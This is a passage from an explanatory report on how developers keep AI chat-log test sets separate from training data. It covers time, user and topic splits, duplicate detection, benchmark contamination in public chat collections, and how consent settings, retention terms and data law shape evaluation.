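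Models trained on later data recommended things that did not yet exist at the time of the test. After training on all ten years of Yelp data, NeuMF did this in 5,205 of its roughly 62,000 recommendations. Its accuracy, measured by how often the hidden choice was among the top 20 recommendations, rose by as much as 65.6% on Amazon music and fell by as much as 38.1% on Amazon electronics. Training on all the later data also moved SASRec from last place to second among the models on electronics, and BPR from second place to last on MovieLens.

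The dates may not explain all of this. Adding five years of data also made the Amazon music training set about six times as large. The two Amazon tests had fewer than 1,000 cases each, so some rank changes could be due to chance. Still, the error has no consistent direction, so a developer who ignored dates cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount.

Leave-one-out splitting remains common. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found it in 77.3% of 75 papers from 2022 to 2024. *SplitLight* (2026), a tool for auditing such splits, found leakage in 89% of test cases in a leave-one-out split of the shopping dataset Diginetica.

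Gusak and colleagues compared leave-one-out with a time split on eight datasets, using 320 configurations of three models. In the most realistic test, the models predicted each choice after the boundary in turn. Leave-one-out ranked the configurations rather differently from this test, with an average rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean identical rankings). Testing one random later choice per user gave a correlation of 0.91 with the realistic test. When the team compared only each model's best configuration, the leave-one-out ranking mostly matched the realistic one. A poor split may therefore do the most harm when a developer is choosing between many similar versions.

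A time split has its own drawbacks. When Gusak and colleagues reserved the last 10% of the records for testing, the test covered only 10% to 44% of users, because the others were not active after the boundary. The first choice after the boundary was also a poor test, since it often followed a long break. On the music service Zvuk, the typical gap before that choice was four days, compared with 14 seconds between other choices. A developer who tested a chatbot only on each user's first conversation after the boundary could similarly miss most of the follow-up questions.

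The length of the test period is also hard to choose. Ji and colleagues note that a short period may contain too few cases, while over a long one people's behavior changes and the model goes out of date. They propose moving along the timeline instead and predicting each test case only from earlier data, which is close to test-then-train evaluation. *RecNextEval* (2026) does this by releasing the data to the model one period at a time.

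Chat logs can leak in the same way. Suppose the online shop recalls a kettle on September 15, and hundreds of customers ask about it. A random split puts some of these conversations in the training set and others in the test set, so the model does well on test questions about the recall. In October the shop's couriers go on strike, and the model has never seen a conversation about a strike.

### Users on both sides of a random split

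A random split of conversations also puts many users in both the training data and the test. If the developer sends each conversation to the test with probability q, a user with k conversations ends up on both sides with probability:

P(both sides) = 1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all of the user's conversations go to the test and that all of them go to training. With a test share of 10%, the probabilities are:

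| Conversations per user | Chance of being on both sides |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The problem looks worse when measured per test conversation. If one of a user's k conversations is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in training is 1 − q^(k−1). This is 90% for a user with two conversations and 99% for a user with three. Almost every test conversation from a returning user therefore has another by the same user in the training data, which may be about the same order, essay or bug.

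The remedy is to assign all of a user's conversations to either training or evaluation. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this with WildChat in *Flipping the Dialogue*, where they trained a model to imitate chatbot users. They removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English conversations, which left 384,336. They then identified users by hashed IP address and country, and assigned 90% of the users in each country to training, 5% to validation and 5% to testing.

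This identification is imperfect, since someone who uses a phone and a home computer may count as two people and appear on both sides of the split, while everyone in an office may count as one. Splitting by user also gives less control over how many conversations each set contains. The validation and test groups each received 5% of users, but the validation group had 22,442 conversations and the test group had 17,943, presumably because some people write far more than others.

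Splitting by user keeps individuals apart, but the held-out users still come from the same product as the training users, so the model is familiar with that population. The 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the users' messages, was 5.6 on the held-out WildChat users and 14.9 on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. PRISM is harder in general, but the trained model's perplexity rose by a factor of 2.7, compared with about 1.5 (from 26.2 to 40.3) for Llama3-8b-Instruct, which the team had not trained on WildChat.

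### Holding out whole topics

A third option is to reserve entire topics, products or types of task for evaluation. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, split their data this way for a guardrail that checks an AI agent's tool calls before they run. They trained it on three of the ten subject areas in the ASB dataset, plus a second dataset, and tested it on the other seven areas and two datasets not used in training. The table compares the guardrail's F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, with that of the best competing model.

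| Test data | ToolSafe's guardrail | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| ASB, seven other areas | 94.8 | 63.0 |
| AgentDojo | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| AgentHarm | 90.2 | 86.4 |

The guardrail beat its competitors on all three, with by far its largest lead on ASB. New subject areas in a familiar dataset may still share that dataset's style and kinds of attack. ASB may also have been unusually hard for the competitors, so source overlap is only one possible reason for the gap.

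A time split estimates how well a model will do on next month's traffic, a user split how well it will do for new customers, and a topic split how well it will handle unfamiliar requests. Models can rank differently depending on the split. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compared a random split, a time split and a split with new users for models that predict how far a post will spread online. On three datasets, the same model came first under every split, but the models in second and third place changed. On another dataset, the top model changed as well.

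### A complete procedure

A developer who wants a general-purpose held-out log set can combine the time and user splits:

1. Assign users to a side before anyone reads the logs. Run each user's ID through a keyed hash, a function that uses a secret key to turn the ID into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same ID. Put the lowest 10% of numbers on the test side. If colleagues share documents or code, hash the organization's ID instead.
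2. Set a date boundary and a gap. Train only on conversations from before the boundary, leave out the next few days, and test only on what follows.
3. Search for exact and near-duplicates between the training data and the test set. Remove the matching records from training.
4. Write the test-side users and the boundary into one exclusion list. Apply it to every dataset that comes from the logs, including data for fine-tuning, reward models, classifiers and synthetic conversations.
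5. Store the test set where only the evaluation program can read it. Record every run, with the date, the model version, the person who requested it and the decision it informed.
6. Retire the set after a fixed number of comparisons, or as soon as someone has read it or trained on it. Then draw a new one from later traffic.

With a hash, nobody chooses which users go into the test, and a user who returns months later keeps the same assignment. Only people with the key can work out which users are on the test side. If a few organizations produce much of the traffic, the developer can group organizations by size and reserve a tenth of each group, as Naous and colleagues divided users within each country.

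Ratings and corrections may arrive days after a conversation, and a second person may continue a case that a colleague started. The gap should be at least as long as these delays usually are.

The exclusion list has to cover everything the developer computes from the data. *Ocean4Rec* (2026) describes a video recommender that used data up to March 31, 2026 and was tested on data from April 1 to 27. Its developers applied the cutoff to the raw logs, user profiles, lists of candidate films and each film's age. They acknowledge that they did not publish the update times of the catalog entries, so an outsider could not fully reconstruct what data the system had on March 31.

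Reward models are easy to overlook because another team often builds them. In *WildReward*, reward models trained on logs outscored some much larger ones, so that team has a good reason to use the entire log store. Synthetic data is even easier to miss, because a conversation that a language model wrote yesterday has no user ID and is dated after the boundary. Each synthetic record should inherit the user and date of the real conversation it was based on.

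### The procedure on one month of logs

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations with 40,000 customers in September, spread evenly over the month. 25,000 customers have one conversation each, 14,000 have three each, and 1,000 business customers have 33 each.

With a random split, about 7,460 of the 10,000 test conversations would come from customers who also had conversations in the training data. The shop follows the procedure instead, training on conversations up to September 18, leaving out September 19 to 21, and testing on September 22 to 30.

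| After this step | Training | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning customers by hash | 90,000 | 10,000 | The model learns nothing from a tenth of the customers |
| Setting the boundary and gap | 54,000 | 3,000 | The test covers only nine days |
| Removing duplicates | 53,600 | 3,000 | The model sees fewer examples of one kind of complaint |

The hash makes the size of the test less predictable. The first figure of 10,000 would typically vary by about 330 conversations, compared with 95 for a random split, mainly because each business customer's 33 conversations are selected or left out together. About 1,000 of the final 3,000 conversations come from only about 100 business customers. If their requests are alike, the test contains less information than 3,000 unrelated conversations would.

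The user split also means that the model has not trained on any test customer's conversations, whereas it will have trained on earlier conversations with many of October's customers. It may serve these customers better than the test indicates. The shop can check this by measuring the failure rate on the 27,000 conversations that training-side customers had between September 22 and 30, which the model has not yet trained on either. The difference between that rate and the test failure rate is an estimate of how much training on customers' earlier conversations helps the model serve them.

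The nine days may also be unrepresentative. If the shop holds a sale in the last week of September, the test will contain more questions about discounts than normal. The 7,000 earlier conversations on the test side are too old for the final test, but they are useful for everyday checks during development.

In the third step, the shop finds close matches in the training data for 300 of the 3,000 test conversations. Fifty of these test conversations use a complaint letter that a consumer website published, and the shop deletes the 400 training conversations that use the same letter. The other 250 are routine requests such as "Where is my parcel?" Customers will send these in October too, so removing them from training would make the model worse at its most common task, and removing them from the test would make it less realistic.

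The shop therefore keeps the stock requests on both sides of the split and reports them separately. Suppose the model fails on 1 of the 250 stock requests and 33 of the other 2,750 conversations. The overall failure rate, 1.1%, is the better forecast for October's traffic. To predict how the model will handle new requests, the shop should use the 1.2% rate on conversations without a close match. With 34 failures, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.6%, and the range is wider still because the business customers' requests are similar to one another.

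The exclusion list also shrinks the other datasets. Suppose the reward-model team has ratings for 2,000 conversations from throughout the month. About 200 belong to test-side customers, and about 720 of the rest date from after September 18. Removing both groups leaves about 1,080. Suppose another team asks a language model to write ten variations on each of 500 real complaints. Without the list, about 500 of those 5,000 variations would be based on conversations from test-side customers.

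Excluding users can also leave gaps in the training data. If only four customers write in Welsh and all four are assigned to the test set, the model gets no Welsh examples in training. The shop will then measure a weakness in Welsh that the split helped cause.

Restricting access leaves the test set unchanged but makes the results harder to act on. Engineers who see only a failure rate cannot tell whether the model misread the question or looked up the wrong order. The shop can release a few failed conversations for diagnosis and drop them from later tests. Dropping only failures would make the remaining set too easy, so the shop should also release and drop the same fraction of successful conversations, chosen at random.

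The shop can use its record of runs to decide when to retire the test set. If it has compared thirty versions on the set, the best score is probably too high, for the same reason that the best score among Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena was. The shop can then replace the set with October's conversations from the same test-side customers. Because the traffic has changed, the new score will not be strictly comparable with the old one, so the shop should run the current model and its predecessor on both sets. Deletion requests will also shrink any set the shop keeps for a long time.

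A retired test set can serve as a regression test indefinitely. Training on it is riskier, because those customers' later logs could no longer test the model on users absent from its training data. The shop could replace them with recent customers, but those may ask different things from old ones. Keeping the same customers in the test split permanently is simpler, though it excludes a tenth of the shop's potential training data.

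### Duplicates that exact matching misses

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the third step. The team trained AI agents on simulated conversations that start from real requests in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They tested the agents on 138 tasks from internal use of an assistant. The training and test data came from different sources, so the team had reason to expect no overlap.

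A comparison of the opening messages of 6,333 training records with the 138 test prompts found no identical messages, no messages with the same first 150 characters, and no messages contained inside others.

They then ran a similarity search, which breaks each message into sequences of two to four characters, gives more weight to rare sequences, and scores each pair of messages from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same mix of sequences). The average over about 874,000 pairs was 0.01, but two pairs scored 0.90 and 0.89. One pair was nearly a paraphrase, about changes to social media algorithms, and the other shared phrasing about rent growth. They removed the training record from each pair before training, and the highest remaining score was 0.75.

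Two prompts out of 138 could hardly have changed the result, but they show that finding no exact matches is weak evidence of no overlap, even for sets with separate origins. The similarity search can miss overlap too, because it compares spelling. Most of the test tasks are in Chinese, and a Chinese prompt shares almost no characters with an English version of the same request. The search also covered only opening messages, although the training conversations average more than nine user messages.

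*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on translated training data, lists paraphrases and translations among the ways test items can enter a training set. It also compares models trained with and without the documents flagged by a text-matching filter, and neither group consistently scored higher on benchmarks. Removing flagged documents may therefore make little difference when pretraining a large model. The experiment is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, where leaked items have raised scores much more. It also can't show the effect of paraphrases the filter missed, because they would have been in both training sets.

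Searching by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about), could catch more paraphrases. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models, tried embeddings and found it difficult to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. For chat logs, a practical compromise is to have a program find the closest pairs and a person read the ones near the similarity threshold.

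A check can also fail because of how the records are formatted. While preparing data for the Arabic model *Jais 3* (2026), its developers found that their filter for web documents would discard all chat data, because chat records store a list of messages and have no plain text field, so they built a separate process for conversations. They also treated variant spellings of Arabic letters as equal when searching for test items. A duplicate search that reads the wrong field will find no matches, so a developer should plant a few known copies in the training data and confirm that the search finds them.

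### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Public logs are the hardest to keep separate because anyone can train on them or make a test from them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem in *WildBench*, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from WildChat. They reserved the tasks before the data became public by arranging with the WildChat team to keep them out of the public dataset. They released a first version in March 2024 and a second in May, each from a different stage of WildChat's data collection.

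They also kept only the last conversation from each device and discarded requests that were too similar to others, using a threshold chosen by inspecting examples. This prevents one person from dominating the test. But the agreement covered only the selected tasks, so the same person's earlier conversations could still be in the public data. A model trained on WildChat might have seen an earlier attempt at the same program or essay.

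WildBench gave up a good deal of representativeness to get difficult, clean tasks. Lin and colleagues kept the mix of task types close to WildChat's, but excluded conversations that were very short, very long, not in English or toxic, and those that several models had rated as easy. The benchmark is useful for comparing models on demanding work, but not for estimating how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. Excluding toxic conversations also removes many of the cases a safety test would need.

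*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, also uses unreleased WildChat conversations. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished human requests. A search found no overlap between its prompts and twenty common tests of finished chatbots. Avoiding overlap means the same prompts aren't used to judge both a reward model and the chatbot it helps to train.

The Tülu 3 developers wanted to train on public conversations and had to find the test items already in them. They compared only users' messages, since developers often replace the replies with new ones. They counted a test item as overlapping if eight-token sequences shared with a single training record covered more than half of the item's tokens. The table shows the share of each test that they found in the two collections. They listed only overlaps above 5%.

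| Test | WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now (jailbreaks) | 54.0% | 90.3% |
| JailbreakTrigger (jailbreaks) | 9.0% | 75.0% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | not listed | 46.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | not listed | 17.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | not listed | 10.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | not listed | 9.4% |

The two jailbreak tests overlapped most with both collections. Do-Anything-Now consists of jailbreaks that people shared online, and users probably pasted the same ones into the chatbots. A developer who fine-tuned on unfiltered LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations would have trained on most of the prompts in two safety tests. LMSYS-Chat-1M's overlaps with general and programming tests also fit what Balloccu and colleagues found, since many people test chatbots with benchmark questions.

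The developers considered a training set contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test. If they had reserved that test for the end of the project, they dropped the entire training set. If they had used the test during development, they dropped the training set only when doing so did not noticeably hurt the model, and otherwise removed just the matching records.

They left out LMSYS-Chat-1M but kept WildChat, because removing WildChat lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score after fine-tuning from 60.1 to 58.9 and its AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 7.5. They removed only the WildChat records that matched safety tests, which made up 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations. The filter matches text, so it would have missed many reworded jailbreaks.

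A filter of this kind protects only the tests that its developers know about. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data included 100,000 of the roughly 241,000 prompts from WildChat's GPT-4 conversations. If a researcher later built a safety test from a random sample of those conversations, about 41% of its prompts would already be in that data. The researcher could find and exclude those prompts because the Tülu 3 developers published their training sets, but for a closed model, only the company could do this.

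## Consent settings, retention and data law

Developers can only split logs between training and evaluation if they are allowed to keep and use them. Users' settings, companies' retention periods and data law all limit which logs those are, mostly to protect privacy. Most of these rules concern whether a company may use a conversation at all, and few prevent it from using the same conversation for both training and evaluation.

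### Settings for consumers

On personal ChatGPT accounts, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's chats. It is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Anthropic has a similar setting for Claude. Users originally had to opt in to training, but since September 2025 they have had to opt out, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Google's Gemini uses one setting, Keep Activity, to control both training and whether chats appear in the user's history, so users can't refuse training and still keep a history, as they can on ChatGPT.

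The table compares the consumer terms, which appear mainly in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention if the user allows training | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 5 years in training pipelines, in de-identified form | 18 months by default, or up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
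| Effect of turning the setting off | New chats stay out of training | Past and new chats stay out of future training | New chats stay out of training, and Google keeps them for 72 hours |
| Effect of deleting a chat | OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless it has already cut the link to the account | Anthropic erases it within 30 days and does not train future models on it | Google keeps the copies that reviewers have read |

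Only Anthropic applies the opt-out to past chats, but opting out does not remove them from finished models or from training runs already in progress. If a ChatGPT user opts out on June 10, the setting does not stop OpenAI from using that user's May conversations for training in July.

Feedback can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Feedback on Gemini can release the last 24 hours of the user's chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, but removes the user ID and does not combine it with the user's other chats. OpenAI may also use sessions from Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work, to improve its models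 whatever the user's setting.

### Business and API customers

The default is the opposite for business customers, whose conversations OpenAI and Anthropic do not use for training unless the customers opt in or send feedback. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and Anthropic normally deletes API data within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Anthropic can keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses after answering, with narrow exceptions. For work and school accounts, Google lets the organization's administrator control the Gemini activity settings. Under its Gemini API terms, Google may use data from free use, but not paid use, to improve its products.

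OpenAI also rewards API customers for sharing data. It offers some of them up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Customers who shared their evaluation data could also run up to seven tests a week for free on the evaluation platform that OpenAI has been phasing out.

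That second offer carries the same risk as pasting benchmark questions into ChatGPT did in 2023, because OpenAI may use shared data to inform the training of future models. If the online shop shares a private test of 500 difficult complaints to get free runs, a later model may be trained on those complaints.

### One permission for training and testing

OpenAI's API sharing page is unusually clear about evaluation. It says that shared data will help "measure model quality, and inform future evaluation and training of models", but customers cannot allow evaluation without also allowing training.

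Consumer terms are vaguer. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* groups improving services, developing them and conducting research under a single purpose, and its example is about training. Google lists "measure performance" next to improving its services, and that phrase could mean testing models or just counting crashes. Anthropic may use feedback both to analyze how effective its services are and to train models. None of the three offers consumers a setting for evaluation alone.

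A setting that let users allow evaluation but not training would be useful. Someone who doesn't want a model to learn from their questions about an illness might still let the company check whether a new model answers them safely. The company would gain conversations that its own terms barred it from training on. It would still need other tests, because the users who chose this setting might not be typical. The present settings only let users choose which conversations the company may use, so the company has to decide which of those to reserve for testing.

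### Project Lily

General permission to use conversations to improve a model can involve people reading them. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September article on the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The article drew on leaked documents and real prompts.

According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor summarizes what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and scores each from 1 to 7. The guidelines discourage flattery, emojis and stock AI phrasing. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that ChatGPT must not claim personal experience, for example by writing "as a chef, I like to". Contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, and they do not handle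 safety reviews. One said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI first runs each conversation through a program called Privacy Filter, which looks for names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations. Contractors also receive a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including a location. In many of the conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange secret.

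Users can keep later chats out of this review by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", but Tom's Hardware notes that the change is not retroactive. When asked whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their chats, OpenAI at first gave no direct answer. It later pointed to a page stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have its improvement setting on.

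A developer can use ratings like these, which compare several replies to one prompt, to train a reward model. The average rating for each version of ChatGPT would also make a convenient launch test. The reporting describes the ratings as a way to train ChatGPT and gives no evidence that OpenAI also tests with them, but a user who leaves the switch on has permitted both uses.

If a company used the ratings for both training and evaluation, the two would share a signal, as in the GPT-4o update. Scores could rise even if the new model got more facts wrong, because the contractors mostly aren't asked to check facts. If the guidelines also changed, a rise in the average score between June and September might only reflect more lenient instructions.

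The memory summary could also carry information between the training and test sets. Suppose a user has ten conversations with ChatGPT, each accompanied by a summary that mentions the user's divorce. If nine go into training and one into a test, the model will have seen the most personal part of the test item nine times. Assigning all of a user's conversations to the same set prevents this, but the company has to do it before it removes the account identifiers.

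### Purpose limitation and storage limitation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has two rules that affect test sets. Purpose limitation requires a company to state specific purposes when it collects personal data and bars it from using the data for incompatible ones. To judge compatibility, the company considers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. Storage limitation lets the company keep data that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. Both rules are more lenient toward scientific research and statistics, provided there are safeguards.

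Purpose limitation could keep training and test data apart, but only if the company first declares training and testing as separate purposes. If a shop tells customers that it will use their chats "to test our assistant", fine-tuning on those chats later is a new purpose, and the shop would have to show that it is compatible with the original one. If the shop instead says "to improve our assistant", it can argue that this covers both uses, though a regulator could decide that the stated purpose is too vague.

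OpenAI and Google rely on legitimate interests for most of this use in Europe. This legal basis lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. Users have a right to object, and the switch in ChatGPT is a simple way to do so.

Under the storage limitation principle, a company needs a reason to keep an identifiable test set and a date when that reason ends. A possible comparison with a future model is a weak reason to keep a conversation about someone's debts for ten years. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but removing a name is often not enough to make data anonymous. The keyed session codes that could have helped in the Navier–Stokes dispute would let the company holding the key identify a user's records again, so the records would still be personal data for that company.

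### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of a system before its release. Validation data, which developers use to tune a system, may come from part of the training set. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also have procedures covering where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of its collection.

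The word "independent" supports using a held-out test, but Article 10 does not specify how to create one. It sets no rules on near-duplicates, users who appear in both sets, or how many times a developer may reuse a test. A developer could follow its wording closely and still have source overlap or selection leakage.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI safety components of certain regulated products. Wide use alone does not make a general chatbot high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document their training, testing and validation data. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025.

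The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 10 therefore shows what developers of high-risk systems will have to do but does not yet bind them.

### Independent test data for medical AI

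The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to keep training and test data separate because a contaminated test gives wrong results. One of the ten principles in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, which the FDA published in 2021 with the Canadian and British regulators, is that training and test sets should be independent. Under this principle, developers should consider every likely source of dependence between the sets, including the patients, the hospitals and the way staff acquired the data.

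A test score can be misleading even if every patient consented to the use of their data for both training and testing. Suppose a company trains a pneumonia detection model on X-rays from one hospital, where staff use a portable machine for the sickest patients. The model may learn to recognize images from that machine. This shortcut would raise its score on new patients from the same hospital, and only a test on images from another hospital would expose it.

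The FDA also has guidance on clinical tests of software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, and it covers reuse of test data. Under this guidance, a company that reuses test cases should draw them at random from a larger, growing collection, limit how often each case appears, and log each use of the data. The algorithm's developers should have no access to the cases and should receive only summary results. These measures address selection leakage as well as item overlap.

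FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it has to find another way to persuade the agency that its evidence is sound. Developers of general chatbots don't need a comparable reviewer to accept their test before release. The FDA's approach would be quite easy to apply to logs, with users in place of patients and products in place of hospitals.

### When users delete test conversations

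A frozen test set lets evaluators compare models over time, but deletion requests gradually shrink it, which widens the margin of error. Deletions may also bias the results, because people are probably more likely to delete private conversations, and a model may fail more often on those.

Suppose the shop freezes a set of 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 mention health, debts or other private matters. Over the next year, customers delete half of the private conversations and a tenth of the others.

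| | Private matters | Everything else | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at the start | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures by the old model | 50 (5%) | 90 (1%) | 140 (1.4%) |
| Conversations after a year | 500 | 8,100 | 8,600 |
| Failures by the old model | 25 (5%) | 81 (1%) | 106 (1.23%) |

The same model's failure rate appears to have fallen from 1.4% to 1.23%. If a new model fails on 1.3% of the remaining conversations, it will look better than the old model's recorded 1.4%, although it is worse than the old model on those conversations. To avoid this mistake, the shop can store the old model's result for each conversation and delete it along with the conversation. It then compares the new model's 1.3% with the old model's 1.23%.

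To estimate the failure rate on the original mix of conversations, the shop can weight each group by its original share:

weighted rate = 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%

For this weighting, the shop needs to keep only a count of the conversations originally in each group. The method assumes that the deleted private conversations were about as difficult as the ones that remain. If people deleted the most sensitive ones, and the model did worst on those, the weighted rate will still be too low. The shop can also replace deleted conversations with recent ones on the same subjects, then run both models on the updated set, as with any new test set.

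Deletion can hide overlap between training and test data too. Suppose the current model was trained on a customer's complaint, and a near-duplicate from another customer went into the test. If the first customer deletes the complaint and the shop removes it from its training files, a later duplicate search will find no match, even though the model has already learned from it. The shop should therefore search for duplicates before training and save the list of affected test items. It could also keep a short fingerprint of the deleted text, but if the fingerprint can be traced to a person, the same privacy rules apply to it.

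OpenAI and Google avoid some of this shrinkage by keeping certain copies after unlinking them from the user's account. This makes a test set more stable but gives users less control over their data.

### When opted-out users are missing

Opt-outs affect a test from the day the developer builds it. If a share o of conversations comes from people who have opted out, the failure rate across all users is:

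overall rate = (1 − o) × (rate for included users) + o × (rate for opted-out users)

Suppose 30% of the shop's conversations come from customers who have opted out. The assistant fails in 2% of those conversations, perhaps because these customers ask about more sensitive matters, and in 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 1.3%, but a test on permitted logs will show 1%, no matter how many logs it includes.

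Commercial defaults can leave out much larger groups. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, excluded opted-out users and all API and Enterprise traffic. A test of shared API data would include many developers who wanted the free tokens but none with zero data retention, which hospitals and banks are especially likely to want.

The feedback exception makes the problem worse if a developer treats rated conversations as representative of all conversations with opted-out users. Suppose these customers have 10,000 conversations with the shop's assistant, including 200 failures. They rate 1% of the successful conversations and 20% of the failures, which gives the shop 98 successes and 40 failures. The failure rate in this sample is 29%, compared with 2% across all 10,000 conversations.

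Weighting by language, subject or country can correct for some known differences, but not for whatever made otherwise similar people opt out. A better approach is to ask some of the missing customers to take part in a test-only study, or to pay people in similar jobs to write realistic requests. The shop could also have a program grade conversations during the short time it has to store them anyway, and keep only the number of failures. Its privacy notice would have to cover this use, and customers who opted out might reasonably object. The count would also describe only the current model, because the shop could not replay deleted conversations with a new one.

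If none of this is possible, the shop can still publish the failure rate along with the group it covers. "1% among customers who allow us to use their chats" is accurate and doesn't imply that the rate applies to everyone.

### Controls on access and use

A purpose tag is a label on each record that lists its permitted uses. The shop could assign the tag "evaluation only" as soon as a test-side customer starts a conversation. Like the exclusion list, the tag would have to cover everything derived from the record, and any program that builds a training set would have to reject records with that tag. A second field would record the customer's consent setting and the date it last changed, because consent and purpose can change at different times.

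Tags on logs fail if one export program ignores them. A separate evaluation store is safer because a training system without credentials for it cannot copy from it by accident. Cursor made this kind of mistake when it accidentally used its own codebase to train Grok 4.5, even though it knew its test depended on private material.

Deleting each test set after six months protects privacy by limiting how long the shop keeps personal data, and helps keep evaluations valid by limiting how long engineers can choose models on the same conversations. The shop can keep the scores, group sizes and dates after it deletes the conversations. It can also check an access log to see whether anyone on the training team has read a set, in which case it has to retire that set early.

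An outside auditor could check whether these controls worked by comparing every ID in the evaluation store with the lists of training data, then having a person look for paraphrases in a random sample of test items. If 1% of the test items had a paraphrase in training and the reviewer recognized every one, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The audit must happen before the records expire. Companies already accept that some records must outlast the data they describe. OpenAI, for instance, keeps an audit record of each erasure request to show that it complied.

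### Controls that companies already use

The best-documented example of such controls is Anthropic's, introduced to detect misuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including customers who previously had zero data retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it is flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

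Anthropic will use this retained business data to manage malicious activity, not to train new models, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The arrangement combines a limited purpose, restricted access, a log and an expiry date. A company could run an evaluation store the same way.

The promise did not satisfy the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning on private questions. The foundation declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 under the retention rule. A promise not to train on the questions protects them less than if the provider had no copy.

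Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a later option for customers that cannot accept this retention. It lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage while automated safety checks continue. Anthropic began introducing it in phases in fall 2026, and eligible customers can use zero data retention in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the protection equivalent to zero retention. OpenAI has a similar option that combines zero data retention with automated safety monitoring and customer-controlled storage.

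These systems separate safety monitoring from training, mainly for business customers. The three companies' public terms do not describe a store of consumer chats reserved for evaluation, or an outside audit of whether test conversations stayed out of training. The companies may have such arrangements internally. Anthropic offers eligible business customers logs of access to their data, so it could give an auditor similar records for a test set without publishing the conversations.
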